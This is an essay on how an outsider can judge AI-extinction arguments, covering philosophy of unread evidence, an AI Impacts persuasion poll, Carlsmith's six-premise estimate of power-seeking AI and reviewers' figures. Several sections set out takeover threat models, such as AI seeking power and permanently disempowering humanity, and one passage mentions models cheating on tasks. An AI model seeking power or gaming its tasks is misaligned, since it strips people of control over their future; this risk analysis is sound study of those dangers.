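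The easiest evidence for an outsider to find is people who have changed sides. A sceptic who became worried after studying the arguments can't have taken up the subject because she was already worried. Likewise, a safety researcher who stopped believing the arguments after studying them can't have taken up the subject because she already rejected them. But individual stories can mislead, because each camp publicises the people who join it and rarely mentions those who leave. An outsider would need to count changes in both directions and divide each count by the number of people who started on that side. Among De Cruz's philosophers, dividing this way reversed the result.

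## May an outsider set aside arguments they have not read or cannot refute?

Safety researchers often tell sceptical outsiders to read the literature, and sceptics often reply that they don't need to. People who worry about AI also skip arguments. In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a detailed criticism of a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that it was rather long and asked for its strongest part, so he could see whether that held up. One reader was dismayed, because people in the field so often complain that critics don't engage with their ideas.

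Nobody can read every argument. Philosophers have tried to work out when it is reasonable to leave one unread, and the best-known dispute about this concerns religion.

### The Courtier's Reply

In *The God Delusion* (2006), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that God almost certainly doesn't exist. Another biologist, H. Allen Orr, complained in a review that Dawkins hadn't engaged with serious religious thought. The biologist and blogger P. Z. Myers defended Dawkins with a parody called "The Courtier's Reply", based on Hans Christian Andersen's story in which swindlers sell an emperor clothes that don't exist. Myers's courtier is indignant that Dawkins has called the emperor naked without reading Count Roderigo of Seville on the leather of the emperor's boots.

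The Count's scholarship assumes that the boots exist, so reading it can't help anyone find out whether they do. Myers's reply works against literature of that kind, but it fails if the unread work defends the disputed premise. In Religion Dispatches' *Can Atheists Simply Ignore Theology?*, the philosopher Eric Reitan explains that Dawkins accepts this. Dawkins agrees that he must answer theologians who argue that God exists, but he sees no more need to study those who assume it than to study the colour of fairies' wings.

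It can be hard to tell which parts of a literature a critic may ignore. *Is the Emperor Naked?* (2013), by an atheist blogger, describes how the exchange usually starts: someone argues against one conception of God, and someone else replies that the argument would fail against a more sophisticated one. Dawkins, for example, argues that a God who could design the universe would have to be very complex, and therefore very improbable. Many theologians hold that God has no parts and isn't complex. If that doctrine makes sense, Dawkins's argument fails against it, even though the doctrine sounds like a treatise on the emperor's boots because it describes what God is like. *The Courtier's Reply* (2011), a blog post that borrows Myers's title, rightly concludes that whether a critic may ignore a part of theology depends on whether it affects the critic's argument.

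Reitan goes further and argues that atheists should study even the theology that assumes God exists. He says that you can check whether an emperor is wearing trousers by looking, but that belief in God is a way of interpreting all of human experience, which you can judge only by trying it on. That may be good advice for someone choosing a religion, but it is impossible to follow as a general rule because there are far too many worldviews to try them all.

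Much of the AI-safety literature also assumes what sceptics dispute. A paper on how to supervise superhuman AI usually assumes that someone may build such a system and that it may have goals its makers didn't intend. A sceptic who doubts these assumptions can often skip the paper without missing any evidence for them. But the sceptic can't skip work that defends them, such as explanations of how training could produce unintended goals or experiments in which models cheat on their tasks. Similarly, a reader worried about whether people will be able to control superhuman AI can often skip an essay about it curing every disease, because the essay usually assumes that they will.

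Anyone who tells an outsider to read more should be able to say what to read. In his *Open Letter to H. Allen Orr* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had himself looked through large piles of recent religious thought, asked Orr which highbrow thinkers Dawkins should have tackled. An outsider has good reason to read an argument if the critic can name it and say which step of the outsider's reasoning it weakens, but learns very little from being told only that the literature is large.

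### Evidence you know you haven't seen

Philosophers use the term "unpossessed evidence" for evidence or arguments that you know exist but haven't examined. Nathan Ballantyne argues in *The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence* (2015) and *Knowing Our Limits* (2019) that being aware of it can make a belief unreasonable. He imagines Sammy, who read a dozen articles and a couple of books about free will in graduate school. She concluded that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. Years later, in a library, she notices several dozen books on the question. Some argue against her view, and she hasn't read them.

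Ballantyne gives three arguments that the books should trouble her. They use the idea of a defeater, something that makes it unreasonable to keep a belief on the evidence you had for it.

One argument is that some readers probably have a defeater for Sammy's view, meaning a good reason to reject it. Someone who had read only the books against the view, for example, would have one. Ballantyne argues that evidence of such a defeater gives you reason to doubt the view too, whatever your own evidence is, unless you can answer it.

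Another is that Sammy has probably overlooked a defeater for her own evidence, given how much she hasn't read.

The last argument is that Sammy's evidence may be an unfair sample. Ballantyne calls a sample fair if every possible sample of the same size was equally likely to be drawn. Sammy's teachers chose most of what she read, so she has reason to doubt that her sample was fair, and therefore to doubt the conclusion she drew from it.

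In *Unpossessed Evidence*, Milburn (2023) rejects all three arguments. To answer the one about other readers' defeaters, he imagines a layman who finds a good objection to his view of government deficits, adopts the opposite view, and then finds a good objection to that. The layman may well be confused, but it doesn't follow that no economist could have good evidence about deficits, because a defeater for one body of evidence needn't defeat every other.

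Milburn challenges the overlooked-defeater argument with the example of Isa, a historian of philosophy who knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease. She has seen hardly any of the medical evidence, but she has no reason to expect the rest to change her mind. Everyone has seen only a small part of the evidence on almost every topic, so that alone isn't a reason to doubt a particular belief.

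On fairness, Milburn points out that a random sample of arguments would be a bad one. Random samples work in opinion polls because each person counts equally, but a single good argument can outweigh a hundred bad ones. If you wanted to understand free will, you would learn more from classic works recommended by specialists on opposing sides than from twelve articles and two books picked at random, most of which would be mediocre.

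Milburn seems right about fairness, so someone reading about AI should ask well-informed people in both camps for their best material instead of trying to read a representative selection. His smoking example is less helpful, because Isa can rely on doctors who have examined the evidence and agree, and there is no such agreement about whether AI will cause human extinction.

### When an unread argument should shake you

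Milburn thinks evidence a person doesn't have can still be a problem for their beliefs, but only if it comes from the right people. His example is Pat, a clever sixteen-year-old who becomes a convinced behaviourist after reading a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. She then hears that Noam Chomsky has attacked behaviourism and persuaded some psychologists and linguists, but she doesn't know his arguments.

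Milburn calls Chomsky a respectable inquirer, meaning someone with a reasonable chance of interpreting the evidence correctly. Pat can't just reason that behaviourism is true and so Chomsky must be wrong, because his criticism gives her cause to doubt the evidence she would rely on. She needs an independent reason to dismiss him, such as the word of a reliable expert who has read his arguments and found that they fail. Without one, Milburn says, she should stop taking behaviourism for granted. A passer-by can ignore a book arguing that the earth is flat, because its author isn't a respectable inquirer.

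On this view, an outsider who hasn't studied the opposing case shouldn't treat either the extinction thesis or its denial as settled. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who fear extinction, and Yann LeCun, who doesn't, are all respectable inquirers about AI by any reasonable standard. An outsider could abuse Milburn's rule by deciding that everyone on the other side is a crank, so the reasons for dismissing someone shouldn't include the conclusion they reached.

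The rule is also limited, because Milburn's argument is only about outright belief, which means taking something for granted in all your reasoning. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% takes neither extinction nor survival for granted, so the argument gives them no reason to raise their estimate to 50%.

Philosophers also disagree about how evidence that a person doesn't have affects their belief. The dispute goes back to examples that Gilbert Harman published in 1973. In one, a woman reads an accurate newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. She doesn't know that officials have since issued false denials, which everyone around her has heard. Many people feel that she doesn't know the leader was assassinated, even though she is right and had a good source.

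Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, writes that Harman would have said the denials take away her knowledge but leave her belief justified. Goldberg rejects this compromise, arguing that the denials either have no effect on what she knows or take away her knowledge by making her belief unjustified. On the second option, a belief can be unjustified because its holder lacks evidence that others could properly expect them to have. Goldberg notes that this is a minority view. If it is right, a minister drafting a law on AI may have a duty to know the main objections, while a bus driver with an opinion about AI doesn't.

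### Arguments you can't fault

Reading an argument doesn't always settle the matter, since you may be unable to say what is wrong with it. Here is a famous trick. Let $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, so that $a^2 = ab$. Then:

$$a^2 - b^2 = ab - b^2$$
$$(a+b)(a-b) = b(a-b)$$
$$a + b = b$$

This means that 2 = 1, and subtracting 1 from both sides gives 1 = 0. The mistake is in the last line, which divides both sides by $a-b$, which is zero. But someone who couldn't find the mistake would still know that 1 isn't 0.

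Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that you can study an argument against one of your controversial beliefs about politics, religion or science, find every step compelling, fail to find a flaw, and still know that its conclusion is false. He argues that it is easier to keep this knowledge if the argument uses methods you don't understand. Someone who has never studied statistics should expect to be fooled by bad statistical arguments, so a statistical argument that looks sound to them is little evidence against their belief.

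Some invented numbers show the logic. Suppose you are 90% sure of a belief and then read an argument against it. If the belief is false, you have a 95% chance of finding the argument flawless. If the belief is true, an amateur has an 80% chance of finding it flawless anyway, but an expert has only a 10% chance. An amateur who can't find a flaw should then be about 88% sure of the belief:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.88$$

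The same calculation gives about 49% for the expert. So the amateur has good reason to stay fairly confident, though slightly less so than before. Fantl thinks that in some cases you needn't lower your confidence at all. On this arithmetic, that would be true only if you were exactly as likely to be persuaded by a bad argument as by a good one.

Fantl concludes that people often shouldn't engage with such arguments with an open mind, meaning a willingness to lose confidence if they can't find a flaw. He says that if you know an argument is misleading, you shouldn't be willing to let it change your mind.

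Ballantyne (2024) replies to Fantl's book in *Let Me Think About It More*. He agrees that you can read an article by industry-funded scientists who deny that smoking causes cancer, fail to find the flaws, and still know that it does. He thinks this is because you know that experts agree and that the scientists may be biased, whereas Fantl thinks that it is sometimes enough for the truth to feel obvious. Someone with no training in statistics, for example, could dismiss statistical evidence for psychic powers because it is obvious to them that nobody has any. Ballantyne objects that an amateur's sense of what is obvious is unreliable on specialised topics, because it hasn't been trained on enough of the evidence.

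This objection seems especially strong for AI. One person may find it obvious that a computer program couldn't take over the world, while another finds it obvious that a superhuman one would. Neither has seen a superhuman program, so their intuitions come from elsewhere, such as films, office software or the history of conquest.

Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who realises that an expert would have to change her mind if she found the argument flawless. The amateur wonders why being lazy should entitle them to keep their own belief. This is less convincing, because the amateur doesn't know whether an expert would find the argument flawless or spot a mistake in a minute. The amateur should find out what experts made of the argument.

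A more basic problem is that Fantl's policy helps only people who were right to begin with. If you mistakenly think you know something, following the policy will keep you from correcting your mistake. Ballantyne points out that people often dispute whether anyone knows the answer to a controversial question.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

The blogger Scott Alexander has a policy that doesn't require you to know the answer already. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, but then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds.

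Reading other cranks got him out of this. Their theories about the ancient world were just as persuasive but contradicted each other, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say and refuses to change his mind, however good the argument.

If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true. Alexander thinks most people, most of the time, should not accept a strange idea just because an argument for it convinces them, since otherwise any swindler or politician could talk them into anything. But he still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and ignores arguments only in fields where he knows little and deceptive arguments are notoriously common.

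His experience with the cranks suggests a test that anyone can try. If five incompatible theories each convince you, at least four of them are false, so your reactions to arguments in that field are unreliable. Someone new to AI safety could read the best case that superhuman AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and then the best case that the danger is negligible. At least one of these is wrong, so a reader convinced by both has learned that their judgement is unreliable on this subject, but not which case, if either, is right.

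### An experiment with 570 people

In 2024 AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, tested arguments for AI risk on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

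Ten of the arguments were real arguments for AI risk. The other was a control. It was introduced like the rest, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

Surprisingly, the control was the third most compelling of the eleven. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, ahead of two real arguments. Across the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average, from a starting average of 24% and a median of 11%.

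These results suggest that many people's ratings had little to do with whether an argument supported its conclusion. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The ranking of the arguments probably doesn't mean much. The average ratings all fell between 2 and 3, and only about 45 people read each argument if the 500 were split evenly, so a new sample could easily move the control several places up or down. Even the difference between the 20% who raised their estimate and the 15% who lowered it could be chance. If the people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would turn up about 6% of the time.

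Some of the changes weren't changes of mind. Participants gave their probability in a text box, with a slider or by choosing a range, and those who used sliders changed their answers more, both up and down, perhaps because they couldn't remember exactly where they had put the slider.

The first, much smaller poll came closer to Alexander's experience with Velikovsky. It listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates went up slightly overall. People may have been agreeing with whatever they read last, but if the counterarguments were good, participants were right to lower their estimates.

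The argument from expert opinion did worst, but participants may have reacted sensibly. A reader pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. The typical participant had started at 11%, so that figure was a reason to lower their estimate.

AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking. The poll also can't show whether people find true arguments more convincing than false ones, because nobody knows which of the ten real arguments are sound. To test that, researchers could give people equally polished arguments for true and false claims about an obscure subject and see how often each kind persuaded them. The poll's results might also be different for someone who spent a week on the arguments instead of a few minutes.

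### What do you fall back on?

If you ignore arguments, you need something else to believe. Alexander's policy works well for ancient history because archaeologists have studied the evidence for decades and mostly agree that Velikovsky was wrong. For medicine, he points to institutions that sift thousands of unreliable studies and tell doctors what to conclude.

Even an established default can be badly wrong. A law student replied to Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* by pointing to the history of eugenics, when distinguished people made very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law with only one dissent. Someone who deferred to the most respected opinion would have supported the law. Alexander is glad that some people never learn to ignore strange arguments, since only they can discover that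 something everyone takes for granted is false.

The extinction thesis has no clear default. AI researchers are the obvious people to defer to, but their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey to 10% in the next one, and Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, calls such predictions unreliable. What sounds weird depends on who your friends are, so it doesn't help to fall back, as many people would, on the view that the idea is too weird to take seriously. In parts of San Francisco it probably sounds weird to say that AI is harmless, and Alexander remarks that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

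History also provides more than one default. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests that AI won't either. But more capable human species have repeatedly replaced less capable ones, which suggests that creating something more intelligent than ourselves is dangerous. Alexander made this comparison in 2023 to show how much depends on which past events you count. Someone who ignores all arguments about AI still needs an argument for choosing one of these comparisons over the other.

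### Does uncertainty mean safety?

An outsider with no reliable default can suspend judgement. People sometimes then act as if the risk were zero, a mistake Alexander named the safe uncertainty fallacy in 2023. In its simplest form, the reasoning is that nobody has any idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We would know nothing about what the aliens wanted, and it would be odd to conclude from this that there was nothing to worry about.

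He was criticizing a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, whose position is more careful than the fallacy. Cowen holds that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press when it appeared. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks long chains of argument about the future tend to make people gloomy, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it will all fit together.

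Cowen doesn't claim that AI will be safe, and he has helped fund alignment work. He favors going ahead because he thinks the unusually stable period many Americans have lived through is ending anyway, so carrying on as before isn't an option. He also argues that AI could bring huge benefits and help with other dangers, and that China might develop it if the United States held back. He saw no realistic prospect of international cooperation to slow it down.

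This is a serious argument, but it relies on predictions about China, diplomacy and the benefits of AI, which a radical agnostic should also be unsure about. Even if every specific scenario is unlikely, the total risk may not be small. If AI could cause a catastrophe in fifty mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.2%, the chance of a catastrophe would be 10%.

Being unsure about a probability also doesn't make it zero. If you think a 0.1% risk of extinction and a 10% risk are equally plausible, you should use the average, about 5%, for most decisions.

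A 5% risk doesn't justify every precaution. Requiring companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were much lower, since the tests cost little compared with developing the models and would catch other problems too. Stopping AI development altogether could delay new medicines and would require countries that distrust each other to cooperate. An outsider who has suspended judgement can support the tests without knowing who is right about extinction, but would need to know much more before supporting or rejecting a halt.

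## How can thousands of papers be reduced to the claims that matter?

Thousands of papers usually contain far fewer distinct claims, because most papers test a detail, extend someone else's method or repeat an argument in new words. An outsider who wants to know whether AI might cause human extinction needs a list of the claims the answer depends on, and some idea of how they fit together, rather than a view on every paper.

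### From papers to claims

A reader can start by writing down a paper's claims as statements that could be true or false. For example, an imaginary paper about using weak AI models to supervise a stronger one might report that the method caught 80% of the stronger model's mistakes on a set of maths problems. Its introduction might say that future AI systems will be more capable than the people who check their work, and its conclusion might recommend that companies adopt the method. The paper has evidence only for the claim about maths problems. The claim about future systems is an assumption, and the recommendation depends on both.

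The reader can then merge the claims that mean the same thing. Hundreds of papers may open with that assumption about future systems, but it takes up only one line on the list. After that, the reader can separate premises from conclusions and mark any premise that several arguments need. It makes sense to check those premises first, since a flaw in one damages every argument that uses it. A language model can draft the list, but someone still has to compare it with the papers.

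Merging claims from different papers takes some care, because papers can divide the same argument differently. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used six premises to set out what he saw as the core argument for existential risk from AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers the same argument in four claims: some AI systems will become capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of these will develop goals that conflict with ours, some of those will seek power to achieve their goals, and humanity will lose control of its future as a result.

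An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* matches the two lists and warns that they aren't identical. Carlsmith's third premise is that it will be much harder to build advanced systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. The review's corresponding claim is only that some capable systems will develop bad goals. Someone who thinks the problem will be easy to avoid, but that one careless company won't bother, could accept the review's claim and reject Carlsmith's premise. The two are similar enough to combine in a first overview, but too different to be given a single probability.

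### One argument, step by step

Katja Grace and Nathan Young have already done much of this work in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. It gives each argument as a few numbered steps, followed by counterarguments and the names of people who have spoken favourably of the argument. AI Impacts also tested these ten arguments on the American public.

One of them is the second species argument, which compares AI to a new species that is cleverer than we are. AI Impacts lists its counterarguments separately, but it is more useful to put each one next to the step it threatens:

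| Step | Counterargument |
|---|---|
| Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better. | The cause may be culture, which lets people share and store knowledge, rather than the intelligence of individuals. |
| A new "species" with better abilities would dominate humans in the same way. | Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but haven't clearly dominated them. |
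| AI will in effect be such a species. | None listed |
| So AI will dominate humans. | Domination needn't mean extinction. Powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. |

The third step's cell is empty, but plenty of sceptics doubt that AI will surpass people in the relevant ways, so an outsider should add their reasons to the table.

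The argument also needs a premise about AI's goals before it can support a conclusion about existential risk. It concludes that AI will dominate humans, which is a disaster only if AI's goals are bad for us. Humans dominate both cats and rats, for example, but cats generally do well under that arrangement.

Carlsmith discusses the same analogy and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. This is the same objection as the one about elephants and beetles, so it doesn't need a new line. He also notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. This objection is new and belongs next to the second step.

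### Ten arguments are fewer than ten reasons

AI Impacts warns in a footnote that its ten arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms. So someone who finds all ten fairly convincing has much less than ten times the evidence that one would provide.

Four of the arguments are about humans losing control of the future. AI systems might take power because they are competent and have bad goals, or they might dominate us as a second species might. People might hand over most decisions because AI makes them better, or events might move too fast for anyone to choose what happens. All four arguments need some version of the premise that a future outside human control would probably be bad, so they all fail if that premise is false.

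Two other arguments apply even if AI does exactly what its users want. AI might help people develop catastrophic technologies and give more people access to them, or it might give some group enough power to impose a future that everyone else would hate. A sceptic who proved that AI will always be obedient would therefore refute the arguments about AI with bad goals, but not these two.

Three of the remaining arguments are vaguer. One is that powerful systems nobody understands are dangerous, another is that AI will intensify harmful competition, and the third is that anything with very large effects brings large risks. The tenth argument, from expert opinion, doesn't describe a way for AI to cause a disaster. Experts presumably formed their opinions partly by considering the other nine, so treating those opinions as a separate reason would count some of the same evidence twice.

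One reader complained that at least half the arguments were poorly defined, and asked how the types of risk differ in what would reduce them. Sorting the arguments by remedy would be a good way to group them. For example, better methods for controlling a model's goals would help with the risk of AI taking power, while limits on who can use a model to design a virus would help with the risk of catastrophic tools.

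### Multiplying the premises

If a conclusion needs all of its premises, its probability is usually much lower than the probability of any one of them. The rule is to multiply, with each premise's probability calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

Carlsmith applied this rule to his six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He gave a 65% probability that such systems will become possible and affordable to build and, if they do, an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build them.

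He gave 40% to the premise that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and 65% to some of these systems then seeking power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage. He put the chance that this would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently at 40%, and the chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. Multiplying gives his total:

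$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

The individual figures are easy to misread. Carlsmith's 40% estimate of the chance that AI would disempower humanity assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the premises in the revised report. He had already warned that the original number was unstable. His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The total also excludes catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI, as well as power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, for which he would have added a percentage point or two.

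### Twelve reviewers, twelve totals

Open Philanthropy invited people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and twelve allowed it to publish them. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the chance of catastrophe above 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, nearly four million times lower. The median was about 3%, but Open Philanthropy hand-picked the reviewers, so the median is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

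The reasons for the gap are more informative than the median. Three of the reviewers reached very different totals from the same six premises: Thorstad, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
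| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 0.1% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 30% | 90% |
| Permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 20% | 0.5% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Total | 5% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, but they gave the same answers on three of the six premises, including how hard it is to make AI safe. They disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, whether people could correct its failures, and how bad losing control would be. Aschenbrenner thought that systems which escaped correction would probably have only slightly wrong values, and that these might even be better than ours. His answer about timing also shows how quickly such estimates go out of date, since in 2024 he argued that human-level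 AI was plausible by 2027.

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that such systems will be possible, and he agreed that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Most of the difference between their totals comes from his answers on the difficulty of building safe systems and on disempowerment, which alone make his total 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Arguing with him about how fast AI is improving would therefore not help settle the disagreement.

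Open Philanthropy later paid for another set of reviews by 21 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments. Their median probabilities were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but much lower for the last three, at 25%, 5% and 40%. They thought it more likely than he did that people would build these systems and have trouble making them safe, but far less likely that this would end in disaster.

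The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, although their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. The person with the middle answer on one premise is rarely the person with the middle answer on the next, so the product of the medians need not equal the median overall estimate. An outsider who wants a group's overall estimate should use its members' estimates of the conclusion itself.

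The 40% for the last premise also differs in kind from the others, because whether a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. A good record of predicting elections doesn't make someone an authority on values.

### Does a long list of steps bias the answer?

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. He was one of several reviewers who worried about what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky argues that you can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a moderate probability.

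A well-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. But surviving the first three stages would have been good evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chance at the fourth should have been well above 50%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the reasoning would have been weak even if he had lost.

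Silver's multiplication was correct. The trouble is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, and to ask how much they would then have learned. Many people are also reluctant to give any step more than about 80%. With ten steps at 80%, the total can't exceed 11%, however good the case for each one is:

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

Carlsmith mentions both problems, and a third, which is that a conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false. As a partial check, he rewrote his argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He admits the agreement isn't very reassuring, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

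Shorter arguments have the opposite problem. "AI will probably escape our control" sounds like one claim, but it may depend on five things all happening. You can guard against both mistakes by estimating the probability of the conclusion directly as well as by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the two answers are far apart, at least one of your numbers doesn't reflect what you believe, and it's worth finding before you quote either answer.

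### Many routes to disaster

Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but thought it was much higher. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) uses the version with three premises and gives them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares suspected that even these numbers were too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. He and Carlsmith differed most on the last premise, that dangerous systems, once in use, would disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Soares gave it 95% and Carlsmith gave it 20%.

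He also thought Carlsmith had set up the problem backwards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2022), he argued that disaster is the default and that survival depends on many conditions. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. A leading company needs enough time to build a safe system, managers who can tell real solutions from fake ones, and enough discipline not to leak its technology. Governments mustn't get in the way. He thinks a failure in any of these would probably lead to ruin, and he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

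This reverses the direction of the bias. If a long list of conditions can make disaster look too unlikely, it can make survival look too unlikely as well. Soares raised this objection himself and accepted that the conditions are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose three things must go right. In a competent world each has a 90% chance, in an incompetent world each has a 20% chance, and there is a 30% chance that our world is competent. Each condition then has a 41% chance overall, and multiplying as if they were independent gives about 7%. The correct figure is three times as high:

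$$0.3 \times 0.9^3 + 0.7 \times 0.2^3 \approx 0.22$$

Soares accepts that listing more problems can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks he is probably right, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence.

A reader called titotal noticed that Soares's list relied on an unstated premise, that an early AI system with bad goals would defeat humanity, and thought this was quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself. The two sides dispute whether success at Go tells us much about defeating eight billion people. Soares's format, a list of conditions for survival, made the premise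 easy to miss, while Carlsmith's version lists it separately.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as a set of conditions that must all hold and Soares's as a set of conditions any one of which is enough for catastrophe. The two structures can be combined. Each route to disaster has premises that must all be true, and there may be several routes. If three routes are independent and each has a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is:

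$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

Routes that share a premise aren't independent. Suppose all three require superhuman AI, which has a 10% chance of being built, and each would then have a 50% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. Each route has a 5% chance overall. The chance that at least one causes a disaster can't be higher than 10%, and it comes to 0.1 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 9%.

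Sharing a premise doesn't always change the total so much. If superhuman AI had a 50% chance and each of the three routes then had a 10% chance, the total would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 13.6%, close to the figure for independent routes. The shared premise would still matter a great deal when news arrived, because news about it would affect all three routes, while news about one independent route would leave the others unchanged. If someone built superhuman AI, the total would double to about 27%. If it turned out to be impossible, the total would fall to zero.

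### Why you shouldn't count studies for and against

When a claim depends on experiments, the outsider may face a hundred studies with different results. The obvious shortcut is vote counting, or judging a literature by how many studies report each result while ignoring their size and quality. The votes are usually statistically significant results, those that would be unlikely (conventionally less than 5% likely) if there were no real effect.

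Vote counting goes wrong because statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as on the size of the effect. *Vote Counting, The Sign Test, Power, Publication Bias, and Outliers* (Coryn and Hobson, 2013) explains that a small study can easily miss a large effect. The statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin worked out the consequences in the 1980s. If each study has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, about 70 out of 100 studies will miss it, and a vote counter will conclude that there is no effect.

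More research makes this worse. The chance that a majority detects the effect is 22% with three such studies, 5% with ten, and less than one in ten thousand with a hundred. Viechtbauer (2016) explains that if studies have low power (a low chance of detecting an effect), vote counting fails to find a true effect as the number of studies approaches infinity. Yet 30 significant results out of 100 would be strong evidence that the effect is real, because chance alone should produce only about five.

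The method can also fail in the other direction. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example in which two small studies, with 50 participants between them, find a large effect and a third, with 550, finds almost none. The vote still favours the effect by two to one. Statisticians avoid both errors by estimating the size of the effect in each study and giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

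Publication bias makes the count even harder to interpret. Researchers and journals prefer positive results, so many negative ones never appear. Suppose an effect doesn't exist, 100 teams look for it, and about five find it by chance. If journals publish all five but only a tenth of the other 95 results, a reader will find about 15 papers, a third of which report the effect. That is slightly more than the 30% in the example where the effect was real, so the reader can't tell from the published share alone whether the effect exists.

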